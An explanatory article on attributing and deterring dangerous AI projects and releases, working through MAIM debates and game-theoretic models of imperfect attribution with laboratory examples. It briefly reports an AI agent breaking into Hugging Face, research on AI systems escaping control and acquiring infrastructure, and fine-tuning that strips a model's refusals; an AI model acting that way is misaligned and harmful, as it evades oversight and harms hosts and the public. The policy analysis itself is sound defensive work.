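# Attributing dangerous AI projects and releases when many actors could be responsible

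## What it takes to say who is responsible for an AI project or release

Attribution means judging, with some degree of confidence, who is responsible for an act. In artificial intelligence (AI), the acts that worry governments include building a dangerous system in secret, publishing one, and using one to do harm. The threat of punishment can help prevent such acts, but only if someone can work out who committed them. This is difficult with AI because several companies and individuals often handle a system before it does any damage.

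In a hypothetical case, a language model that gives competent help with breaking into computer networks appears anonymously on a public download site. Tests show that it descends from a model that a large firm trained. Unknown people have trained it further, on chips rented through a reseller, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The site has an email address for the account that uploaded the model, and thousands of people have copied the model by the time anyone complains.

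This chain starts with the base developer, the organisation that trained the original model. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Weights that a developer doesn't release can still get out through theft or carelessness. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it usually costs a small fraction of the original training. It produces a derivative model, as does merging or compressing another developer's weights. Someone without the weights can instead use distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs.

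The chips belong to a compute provider, a company that rents out hardware for training and running models. Its customer may rent capacity to a second customer, who may rent it to a third (nested tenancy), so the provider can have complete billing records and still not know who is using the chips. Any of these customers may be a front company, which rents in its own name for a principal it does not disclose. The download site is the host, a service that stores a model for download or runs it for users. In the invented case, the base developer can recognise its own weights, the reseller knows who paid, and the host has the uploader's account, but none of them has all of this information.

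### Four acts and three questions

Cyberattack investigators have long had to separate several meanings of "who did it". Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. An engineer who wants to stop hostile traffic can work with a network address, a prosecutor needs a defendant, and a government considering sanctions needs a company or a state. All three judgements carry some factual uncertainty, and Lin treats naming the ultimately responsible party as a legal and political judgement as well.

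With AI, the "machine" may also be a file, and the act in question may be any of four.

| Act | Which machine or file? | Which people? | Which organisation answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training project | The data centre or rented chips doing the training | The engineers, and whoever pays them | The company or state that ordered the work |
| Release or leak | The first public copy, and the system it came from | The uploader, or the insider or intruder who took the weights | The developer that chose to publish, or the sponsor of the theft |
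| Derivative model | The base weights underneath the changes | Those who did the fine-tuning | Their employer or client, and possibly the base developer |
| Harm done with a model | The model, and the account or server running it | The operator who set it to work | The operator's organisation, or a developer that lost control of its own system |

Answering the question in one column does not necessarily answer the question in the next. A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another, might identify the weights underlying the unsigned model without revealing who changed them. Finding the base developer's weights there does not make that developer the culprit. If it published them lawfully, how far it is responsible for what strangers did with them is a question of liability law. By contrast, an intelligence service may be fairly sure which government is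 behind a hidden project without knowing which building it occupies.

Harm done with a model is also hard to attribute because the victim and the company that runs the model each see only part of what happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents, systems that use a model to plan and act on their operator's behalf. The victim sees the intrusion or the scam calls but not the account behind them, while the company has logs for each account but can't see what the agent did outside its systems. In 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a large host of open models. Hugging Face contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

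Chocron and colleagues consider ordinary investigation good enough for single incidents but too slow for large numbers of them. They propose planting distinctive material where the agent will read it, then asking the companies that run models to search their logs for it. This works only if a company is running the agent's model. Someone who has downloaded the weights and runs them on private hardware leaves no log with anyone else, so the method would miss many users of the model in the invented case.

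According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, investigators can at first trace an agent's lineage through the laboratory that built it, its fine-tuning and the setting in which it was deployed, but this becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. It is unclear whether AI will help or hinder investigators overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI can process large amounts of complex evidence but may also let one attacker imitate another's style. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) supports the second point with experiments in which agents imitated known hacking groups, and those with the same training data and tools left the same traces.

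Investigators can miss an act that happened (a detection failure), notice it but blame the wrong actor (misidentification), or perceive an act that never took place (a false alarm). In a false flag, the culprit causes the misidentification by disguising the act so that someone else gets the blame. The fine-tuners in the invented case would have been attempting a false flag if they had uploaded their model from an account in a competitor's name.

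### Punishment, denial and the cost of doubt

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay on a plan to deter AI projects by sabotage, David Abecassis defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching a downside to it. He distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment adds a downside outside the act itself, so the actor may succeed and still end up worse off, as when economic sanctions follow a military attack. Denial makes the act more likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly.

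Deterrence by punishment requires knowing whom to punish, but deterrence by denial does not. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies on denial. It proposes to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which protects against attackers whether or not anyone can identify them. On the need for attribution, Finlay and Payne observe in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that in practice a state often cannot respond to a threat without knowing where it comes from and potentially who is responsible. They also note that in law a state is responsible only for acts attributable to it.

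Doubt about who is responsible weakens deterrence, and multiplying the penalty by the chance of correct attribution gives a first estimate of how much. Suppose the penalty for releasing a dangerous model is 100, in any unit, and the releaser sees a 30% chance of correct attribution. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 100 = 30. A releaser who cares only about the average outcome and stands to gain 50 would hold back if punishment were certain, but would go ahead at 30%. The threat deters such a releaser when *p* × *L* is greater than *g*, where *p* is the chance of correct attribution, *L* the penalty and *g* the gain. In this example, deterrence would take either a chance of correct attribution above 50% or a penalty above about 167.

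The 30% chance can be the product of two probabilities. If somebody notices 60% of such releases and investigators name the right culprit in half of those, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Detecting more releases would therefore strengthen the threat even if investigators got no better at identifying culprits. The calculation leaves out the chance that an innocent party is penalized, which further weakens a threat against several suspects because holding back no longer guarantees that they avoid the penalty.

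The formula depends on the releaser's own estimate of *p*. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that all deterrence requires aggressors to think they might get caught. It warns that AI may change their calculation, for example through sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. But Lin argues that an attacker can never be fully confident of staying hidden. Doubt about whether they will be caught therefore lowers the penalty attackers expect, but not to zero.

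A government may also be sure who is responsible but hesitate to act because it cannot prove it to others. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Security Priorities* that the United States generally traces major cyber operations to their source, often to a specific group, but that publicly credible proof is harder to establish, and without it adversaries have some room to deny involvement. They are discussing attacks on, and theft from, American AI companies, and they give no success rate. If the same holds for dangerous models, *p* has to include the chance that the government acts on what it believes.

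### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The dispute over whether deterrence in AI needs attribution at all grew out of a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state. Rivals who see this coming would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

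The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and then broader hostilities. Hendrycks has said that one trigger should be thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research with no humans involved. He expects such an effort to take months, long enough for rivals to be able to notice and disrupt it.

Most of this is denial, as MIRI's essay points out, because sabotage works by making the project fail. The saboteur therefore needs to know less. To wreck a training run, it must find the data centre, which settles the question about the machine, but it can leave the other two questions open. Hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are punishment, and a state that resorts to them has to know which government it is punishing.

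In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, and find that AI does not meet one of them, clear attribution. They argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits of operation, and that an autonomous swarm with no clear operator would leave nobody to punish. These arguments concern who is behind an attack carried out with AI, rather than whose project a data centre is serving. They come closest to the second question when discussing another condition, visibility, where they suggest that distributed computing or underground data centres might let a project proceed in relative secrecy.

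Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". They mean attribution of the sabotage, because a developer that fears a ruined training run has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who ruined it. They add that critics are applying the standards of retaliation to a scheme that acts before any attack. Both points are sound. The second answers Wildeford and Delaney, since a state that strikes first doesn't need to find out who attacked it, though it still has to decide which project to strike.

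In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress through false alarms and detection failures. The American government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, wrongly conclude that China is surging ahead, and prepare sabotage. American spies could also miss a powerful new model design. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials and needed far less infrastructure than they associated with a model of that quality. He also counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with many sites. Arnold does not discuss how to identify a project's owner, but dispersal makes that harder too, because an agency that finds one site may not know whose work goes on there.

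Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They expect inspections and checks on the location of chips to improve visibility. According to MIRI's essay, this last step is circular, because states are supposed to win transparency by threatening sabotage but need transparency to know when a threat is justified.

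Both sides are confident about identifying who is responsible partly because they assume there are few actors. Abecassis sets his analysis between the governments of the United States and China, and Wildeford and Delaney do much the same. With only two actors, a giant data centre on one country's territory is good evidence of whose project it is. Abecassis's checklist for successful deterrence has seven entries, including a red line that the deterrer can monitor and a credible will to respond, but none is about identifying who crossed the line. That omission matters once there are dozens of capable developers and chips can be rented in third countries through resellers.

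States also need to identify who is responsible if sabotage turns out to be weak. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them, because a developer can go back to the last undamaged copy of its model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. If delay alone would not deter a state that hopes for world dominance, he argues, deterrence has to depend on wider punishment. Sabotage is even less useful after a release, because a strike on a data centre cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

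## Formal models of threats against several suspects

When several actors could be responsible, how likely a government is to blame one of them depends partly on how the others behave. Multiplying a penalty by the chance of correct attribution leaves this out. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this dependence mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. Cyberattacks prompted their work, but they point out that pollution raises the same problem, because an inspector can measure it without knowing which polluter is responsible. A government that finds an unsigned dangerous model online is in a similar position if several laboratories could have made it.

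### The model

There are *n* possible attackers and one defender. In each round, with probability γ, a randomly selected attacker gets an opportunity to attack and either takes it or holds back. The defender then receives a signal, *s*, which represents all its evidence about what happened. After a cyberattack, this might include the location of the servers and the style of the code. After the release of an AI model, it might include the result of a provenance test and the details of the uploader's account. One possible signal, the null signal, corresponds to business as usual.

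The defender next decides whom to punish, if anyone. Punishing attacker *i* gives the defender a benefit of y_i if *i* is guilty and y_i − 1 if *i* is innocent. Since y_i is always below 1, punishing an innocent party leaves the defender worse off. The benefit could come from stopping an attack still under way, from a reputation for hitting back, or from satisfying a public that wants revenge. An attacker gains x_i by attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it, so all gains are in units of the penalty. The defender loses more from an attack than it can recover by punishing the culprit, so it would always prefer to deter attacks.

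Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the defender's belief that *i* is guilty after signal *s*:

β_i^s = γ p_i π_i^s / (n π_0^s + γ Σ_j p_j(π_j^s − π_0^s))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β_i^s | The defender's belief, between 0 and 1, that attacker *i* is guilty after signal *s* |
| γ | The probability that some attacker has an opportunity in a given round |
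| n | The number of possible attackers |
| p_i | The probability that *i* attacks when it has an opportunity |
| π_i^s | The probability of signal *s* if *i* attacked |
| π_0^s | The probability of signal *s* if nobody attacked |
| Σ_j | The sum over all the attackers, including *i* |

Attacker *i* has an opportunity to attack with probability γ/n, takes it with probability p_i, and then produces signal *s* with probability π_i^s. The product of these is the probability that *i* attacked and the defender saw *s*. Dividing it by the total probability of seeing *s*, including cases where someone else attacked or nobody did, gives the defender's belief that *i* attacked. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by *n* gives the form above.

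The defender punishes *i* when the benefit, y_i, exceeds the probability that *i* is innocent, 1 − β_i^s. A defender with a benefit of 0.5 needs to be more than 50% sure, and one with a benefit of 0.2 needs to be more than 80% sure. A suspect can therefore escape punishment either because the defender is reluctant to punish or because the evidence is weak.

An attacker *i* attacks when its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its own chance of punishment. Punishment of the innocent affects this calculation only through false alarms, in which the defender punishes *i* when no attack has happened. If false alarms are possible, holding back lowers *i*'s chance of punishment by less. If the defender sometimes punishes *i* for someone else's attack, *i* is worse off, but its incentives stay the same because holding back wouldn't prevent that punishment.

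### Three laboratories

Suppose that three laboratories, A, B and C, could each release a dangerous model, and that each does so in 20% of its opportunities. There are no false alarms, so π_0^s is zero for every signal that points to a laboratory, and γ cancels out of the formula. If A is responsible, the evidence points to A with probability 0.6. If B or C is responsible, it points to A with probability 0.2. When the evidence does point to A, the government's belief in A's guilt is

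(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

With a benefit of 0.5 from punishing the guilty, the government's threshold is also 0.5, and it punishes A.

Now suppose that C starts releasing models in 60% of its opportunities, while A and B carry on as before. The same evidence against A now gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04 + 0.12), or about 0.43. A escapes punishment, although neither its conduct nor the quality of the evidence has changed. The government doesn't punish C instead, because its belief in C's guilt is also 0.43. If the government's benefit were 0.7, its threshold would be 0.3, and it would punish both laboratories knowing that at least one was innocent.

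False alarms can have a similar effect. Suppose all three laboratories are back at 20%, one of them has an opportunity in every round, and evidence against one of the three turns up in 5% of the rounds without a release. If these false alarms fall evenly on the three, belief in A's guilt drops from 0.6 to 0.5, which no longer clears the threshold. A 5% error rate has such a large effect because rounds without a release are four times as common as rounds with one.

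Consistent with such a threshold, the United States did not retaliate after Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into military networks in the early 2000s. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out rogue Chinese civilians, or another country that had made China look responsible. Baliga attributes the lack of retaliation to the difficulty of identifying the attacker, though a government may have other reasons not to confront China.

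### More suspects and weaker evidence

Even a lone suspect can be hard to deter if the defender isn't sure that an attack happened. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, adapted the model to a single attacker. Suppose the defender sees signs of an attack 60% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, and loses as much from a mistaken response as it gains from a correct one. If the penalty is severe enough to make the attacker hesitate, their formula gives an attack rate of 0.05 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 8% of opportunities. Raising the penalty further does not lower that rate, because if the attacker struck less often, most signs of an attack would be false and the defender would stop responding to them.

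Adding suspects does not necessarily make attribution less reliable. Suppose there are ten laboratories instead of three, each still releasing a dangerous model in 20% of its opportunities. The evidence points to the right one with probability 0.6, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, at about 0.044 each. Belief in A's guilt after evidence against A is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 9 × 0.044), which is still 0.6. Each added laboratory is another possible culprit, but it also receives some of the errors that would have fallen on the others. As long as all the laboratories are equally active and equally easy to identify, the belief equals the accuracy of the evidence, however many there are.

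If a release by any of the other nine instead points to A with probability 0.2, as it did when there were only three laboratories, belief in A's guilt falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 9 × 0.2), or 0.25. With four laboratories it is already down to the threshold of 0.5, and with five it is 0.43.

Mistaken attributions could concentrate on A in this way if A had published an open-weight model that most of the newcomers used as their starting point. A provenance test would then trace the dangerous model to A's weights no matter who fine-tuned it. Evidence could also become less informative about everyone, as it does when intruders share the same AI tools. But some clues do not depend on technique. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists political tensions, a trail of money or stolen data, and the ownership of the servers that direct an attack. How well a threat will work therefore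 depends less on the number of capable developers than on how often one developer's release produces the same evidence as another's would.

Adding developers can still increase the number of dangerous releases. The model holds γ fixed, so newcomers share the existing opportunities with everyone else. If each newcomer instead brings its own opportunities, the total number of dangerous releases will rise even though every developer faces the same threat as before.

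### How one actor's aggression emboldens the others

Baliga and colleagues' main result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive and everyone can react, every attacker attacks at least as often as before and the total probability of an attack rises. An attacker is more aggressive if its gains from attacking tend to be larger. Any evidence of an attack then makes the more aggressive attacker more suspect and the others less suspect, so the others face less punishment for anything they do and attack more. A defender that becomes more willing to punish has the opposite effect on all the attackers.

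In the example of the three laboratories, suppose the gain from releasing a dangerous model varies from one opportunity to the next, with every value between 0 and 0.75 equally likely, and the penalty is still 1. At first, the government punishes whichever laboratory the evidence points to, so each laboratory faces a 60% chance of punishment if it releases a model. A laboratory therefore releases only when its gain is above 0.6, which happens in 20% of its opportunities.

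Then C's prospects improve. Its gain can now be anything up to 1.5, and is above 0.6 in 60% of its opportunities. If A and B did not change their behaviour, the government would be only 43% sure of A's guilt and would not punish it. But A and B would then release at every opportunity, and evidence against them would become convincing again. The equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, lies between these extremes. A and B each release in 30% of their opportunities. When evidence points to A, the government is exactly 50% sure of its guilt, and it punishes A in 87.5% of such cases. Baliga and colleagues note that a probability like this can also represent the severity of a punishment, so it could equally be a sanction at 87.5% of full strength.

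Across the three laboratories, the share of opportunities that end in a release has risen from 20% to 40%. A third of the increase comes from A and B, whose own gains did not change. They did not have to imitate C or communicate with it. In Kellogg Insight, Baliga gives the example of the United States becoming quick to suspect Russia. China or France could then hack American targets, because the Americans would probably blame the Russians. He concludes that cyberwarfare is "inherently multilateral", unlike the nuclear standoff between one attacker and one defender.

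This result is proved for a model and doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice. Baliga and colleagues' examples are mostly false flags that pointed to a more suspect country. They show that attackers value cover, but not that attackers become more active because a rival did, which is what the result predicts. The result also assumes that the defender decides how to respond only after an attack, and it holds only partly if the defender can commit to a response in advance.

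### Why there is only one equilibrium

Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has exactly one equilibrium, even though each attacker's aggression encourages the rest, which might seem likely to set off a spiral that ends with everyone attacking. Economists who model crime waves often do find something like this spiral. More crime strains the police, which makes crime safer and leads to still more of it, so the same city could settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

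The difference is that suspicion depends on how active each attacker is relative to the others, whereas the police can be overstretched by the total amount of crime. If A and B followed C to 60%, all three would be equally active again, and the government's belief that A was guilty, given evidence against A, would return to 0.6. The government would go back to punishing A every time, so a rate of 60% would no longer be worthwhile for A.

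The proof generalises this reasoning. If there were two equilibria, one attacker's rate of attack would rise by the largest proportion from one to the other. Everyone else's rate would rise by less, or fall, so this attacker would be at least as suspect as before after any given signal. It would therefore face at least as much punishment when it attacks and have no reason to attack more often, which contradicts the assumption that its rate rises. False alarms strengthen the argument, because a given signal is less likely to be a mistake when everyone attacks more often.

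In this model, a wave of dangerous releases can start only if the gains, the penalties, the evidence or the government's willingness to punish change, not merely because each laboratory expects the others to misbehave. Undoing that change would bring the rate of dangerous releases back down. However, the model is static and leaves out anything that might make a wave hard to reverse, such as weights that remain in circulation.

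### Minor suspects

Baliga and colleagues also compare attackers that differ in how aggressive they are, assuming the evidence is equally good against all of them. The more aggressive attackers attack more often, but they also require a larger gain before attacking, because they are more suspect and face more punishment. In the example, C releases only when its gain is above 0.6, while A and B release when theirs is above 0.525, so C releases twice as often as A. If all three had required a gain of 0.6, C would have released three times as often as A.

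Suppose a government responds to these figures by announcing that it will punish only C. A and B then release at every opportunity, and some of their releases produce evidence against C. If C continues to release in 60% of its opportunities, evidence against C is now correct only 47% of the time (0.36 / 0.76). That is below the government's own threshold, so ignoring A and B leaves it unable to act on evidence against C.

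This argument was aimed at American cyber policy. The Defense Department's 2018 strategy concentrated on China and Russia. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an essay by the same three researchers in The National Interest, warns that such a focus encourages other countries to attack, which creates new opportunities for China and Russia.

A policy on dangerous AI that threatened only a few leading developers could run into the same difficulty, because small firms and anonymous fine-tuners could provide cover. They would do so only where their work could pass for a leading developer's. Almost anyone could have made a derivative of a popular open-weight model, but few organisations can pay for a training run that costs billions of dollars, so small developers provide little cover there.

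### Assumptions that fit AI poorly

At most one attacker has an opportunity to attack in each round. Baliga and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if opportunities arise independently at random moments, no two will coincide exactly. They add that the model still works for simultaneous attacks if the costs and benefits of each attack add up and the evidence about one is independent of the evidence about another.

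Neither condition can safely be assumed for AI. Two derivatives of the same base model share many features, so evidence about who made one may also bear on who made the other. Penalties don't always add up either, because a second penalty adds little if the first would already bankrupt the company. A laboratory that expects ruinous sanctions for someone else's release therefore has less to lose from a release of its own, so wrongful punishment would weaken deterrence, which cannot happen in the model. A hidden training project also lasts for months and may overlap with several others. Finally, each attack in the model has one author, whereas a harmful derivative may come from both a developer that published the weights and a stranger who removed the safeguards.

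In the model, the defender also has a complete list of suspects and knows roughly how aggressive each one is. Suppose that an unknown fourth laboratory, D, has as many opportunities as each of the others, takes 60% of them, and produces evidence against A with probability 0.2. If A, B and C still take 20% of their opportunities, a government that saw evidence against A and was unaware of D would still be 60% sure of A's guilt and would punish it. The correct figure is 0.12 / 0.32, or 37.5%. Something like this happened in 1998, when American investigators first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

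A government could add "somebody unknown" to its list as an extra suspect, but it would have to guess how often this suspect acts and could not threaten them. The known laboratories could also escape punishment by letting suspicion fall on the unknown suspect. In the example, a government that correctly allowed for D would be only 37.5% sure that A was responsible and would not punish A.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops the assumption of a known list of players, but to answer a different question. It examines the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a science-fiction novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation which detects another should strike it at once. Dam calls a list of players an open roster if no player can know that it is complete. In this setting, a player that has located another must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Meanwhile, players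 it has not seen may attack it, help it or strike its neighbour.

Dam asks when a player's best course of action, chosen as if there were no unseen players, remains the best once there might be some. If nothing limits what unseen players might do, that course is guaranteed to remain the best only if the probability that one of them acts is at most m / (m + a(n − 1)). Here *m* is the extra survival time that the course offers if no unseen player acts, *a* is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and *n* is the number of later steps that the player cares about. In one example, a neighbour is certain to keep attacking, and striking it adds 0.722 steps to the player's expected survival. If *a* is 0.9 and the player cares about two later steps, the limit is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 45%. With two hundred later steps, it falls to about 0.4%.

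The player already knows whom it would strike and doesn't have to find out who committed a past act, so none of this involves attribution. Dam lists the model of Baliga and colleagues, along with two other models of attribution, among those with a known roster. The result suggests a separate reason for caution, that a strike may provoke someone the striker has not noticed, but it does not extend the belief formula to an incomplete list of suspects.

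Baliga and colleagues also assume that one attacker's conduct has no direct effect on another's gain. This is doubtful for AI developers, who compete. A laboratory might feel forced to match a rival's release, in which case competition would add to the emboldening effect. But a dangerous capability might also be worth less to a laboratory once someone else has published it, in which case competition would counteract the emboldening effect. The model cannot show which of these two opposing effects would be stronger.

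Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender would retaliate if it knew who was responsible. The Stimson Center (2025), by contrast, argues that cyber deterrence is primarily "a question of political resolve". A government that depends on its leading AI company for military contracts might not retaliate against it. Defenders also have options short of punishment. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled when a victim does better to tolerate an attack and when it should publicly assign blame.

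Other models change the defender but include only one suspect. Welburn and colleagues let the defender make unverifiable claims about how strongly it can retaliate. In their 2019 paper, vague claims can deter the attacker, but under some conditions the defender does better when its claims lead to more attacks. One reason is that a defender that is attacked more often is less likely to be retaliating by mistake. A later version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), has the same two findings. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) replaces the single defender with a coalition of states that vote on whether to retaliate, each according to its own intelligence and willingness to act. This is closer to the position of governments that would have to agree on sanctions against a developer, but the model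 has only one adversary, so an attack cannot be blamed on a rival.

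## Formal models of better evidence, advance commitment and false flags

In the examples so far, the laboratories change their behaviour while the quality of the government's evidence stays the same. A government can also try to improve its evidence, for instance by scanning more download sites or paying for better provenance tests. Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements always strengthen deterrence, while others can make every attacker more active. Applying these results to AI developers is an inference.

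### Improvements that always help

Reducing false alarms always helps deter attacks. It makes evidence of an attack more convincing, so the defender is more willing to act on it, and it makes actors who hold back less likely to be punished by mistake. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. Baliga and colleagues argue that preventing such mix-ups would make the United States more willing to retaliate for real intrusions. This suggests that a government could strengthen its threats against AI developers by getting better at recognising harmless models.

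Detecting more attacks also helps if the newly detected ones are as easy to attribute as the rest. The defender's belief then depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, so doubling the detection rate has the same effect as halving the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example with false alarms, the government is 50% sure of A's guilt when the evidence points to A. If it noticed only half of all releases, it would be 43% sure. It could return to 50% by noticing all releases or by halving false alarms, from 5% of the rounds without a release to 2.5%.

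More surprisingly, a defender can gain by missing some attacks. In the equilibrium with an aggressive laboratory C, A and B release models in 30% of their opportunities, and evidence against A is right only half the time. A third of that evidence comes from C's releases. Suppose the government stopped noticing the C releases that look like A's or B's. It never punished C for them, so C's incentives would stay the same. But evidence against A would be right 75% of the time, so the government would always act on it, and A and B would go back to releasing in 20% of their opportunities.

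A real government can't choose to miss only the confusing releases, and detection has uses besides punishment, such as asking hosts to take a model down. The inference for AI is therefore modest: a programme that finds many more unsigned models without showing who made them may deter less than one would expect from its detection rate.

### Detecting more attacks but confusing their authors

Such a programme could even make matters worse. Baliga and colleagues show this with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each round, there are three equally likely cases: only Israel can attack, only Saudi Arabia can, or neither can. There are no false alarms. Iran then improves its detection of Israeli attacks, which changes the probability of each kind of evidence as follows.

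| Attacker | No sign of an attack | Clue 1 | Clue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran's benefit from punishing the guilty is 1/4, so it must be more than 75% sure of a country's guilt before it retaliates. On a scale where the penalty is 1, an attack is worth 1 to Israel in four-fifths of its opportunities and 1/2 in the rest. An attack is worth 1 to Saudi Arabia in half of its opportunities and 1/4 in the others.

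Before the improvement, clue 2 can come only from Saudi Arabia, and clue 1 comes from Israel 76% of the time. Iran retaliates after either clue. Israel faces a 2/3 chance of punishment, which deters it when its gain is 1/2. Saudi Arabia faces a 1/3 chance, which deters it when its gain is 1/4. Israel therefore attacks in 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 1/2.

After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them look like Saudi ones. If neither country changed its behaviour, clue 2 would come from Israel 62% of the time and from Saudi Arabia 38% of the time, so Iran would no longer be sure enough to punish either. Saudi Arabia, which used to face punishment only after clue 2, then attacks at every opportunity. With those extra attacks, clue 1 comes from Israel only 62% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.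 Both attack probabilities, previously 4/5 and 1/2, are now 1, and Iran never retaliates.

The collapse is so complete partly because Iran's confidence after clue 1 was initially barely above its threshold. If Iran needed to be only 60% sure, it would keep punishing Israel after clue 1, and Israel would still attack in 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in all of its own.

Something similar could happen to a government that began scanning every download site. It might find all of laboratory A's dangerous releases but mistake a third of them for B's, perhaps because both laboratories build on the same open-weight model. By inference, deterrence would fail first for B, even though B's own releases were as easy to detect as before.

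### A conclusive clue that is often missing

Better evidence can backfire even when there is only one suspect. In Baliga and colleagues' next example, the United States looks for attacks from North Korean servers. It sees this clue in 3/4 of the rounds when North Korea attacks and 1/4 of the rounds when it doesn't. The United States has to be 50% sure before it retaliates, and North Korea gains 1/3 by attacking. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in 1/4 of the rounds, so the clue is right half the time. The United States retaliates 2/3 of the time when it sees the clue.

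American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, so finding it is conclusive. It appears in a quarter of North Korea's attacks. Another half produce only the server clue, and the remaining quarter leave no trace. The absence of the snippet is now some evidence that North Korea was not responsible. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, it would be responsible in only 40% of the cases where the server clue appeared alone, and the United States would stop acting on that clue. The snippet is not enough to deter North Korea, because a 1/4 chance of punishment is smaller than the 1/3 gain.

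In the new equilibrium, North Korea attacks in 1/3 of the rounds. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but only 1/3 of the time when it sees the server clue alone. It is worse off than before because the additional attacks harm it more than retaliating with certainty helps it. It still has all the information it used to have, but it cannot make itself ignore the missing snippet.

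Deterrence depends heavily on how often analysts find the snippet. If they found it in just under a third of attacks, North Korea would attack in about 37% of the rounds. If they found it in just over a third, the snippet alone would deter North Korea completely. Real attackers' gains vary, so the change would probably be less abrupt. Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake. A defender that is almost sure who attacked will punish nearly every time anyway, so more certainty adds little, and the defender hesitates in other cases because the conclusive clue is missing.

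For AI, the snippet might correspond to a fingerprint that a laboratory plants in its models and that fine-tuning sometimes destroys. An unsigned model without the fingerprint would look less like that laboratory's work, so a government that used to act on weaker signs might no longer act. This is an inference, and it wouldn't apply if the fingerprint survived often enough that it alone deterred the laboratory.

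Both examples assume that attackers know how good the evidence is. An improvement they never learn about can only help the defender. A government might therefore want to keep a new provenance test secret, but Edwards and colleagues point out that outside experts may doubt an attribution based on classified methods.

### Committing to a response in advance

The United States would do better in the North Korean example if it could commit in advance to keep acting on the server clue. In the basic model, the defender chooses its response after an attack, when punishment can no longer prevent it. A defender that commits beforehand can also consider the attacks its threat will prevent. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker then attacks more often than without the commitment, and that, for each attacker, there is some kind of evidence after which the defender punishes it at least as often.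 They suggest that a government could commit itself through a military doctrine that penalizes commanders who depart from it. For AI developers, a law that imposed sanctions automatically once the evidence met a stated standard might have the same effect.

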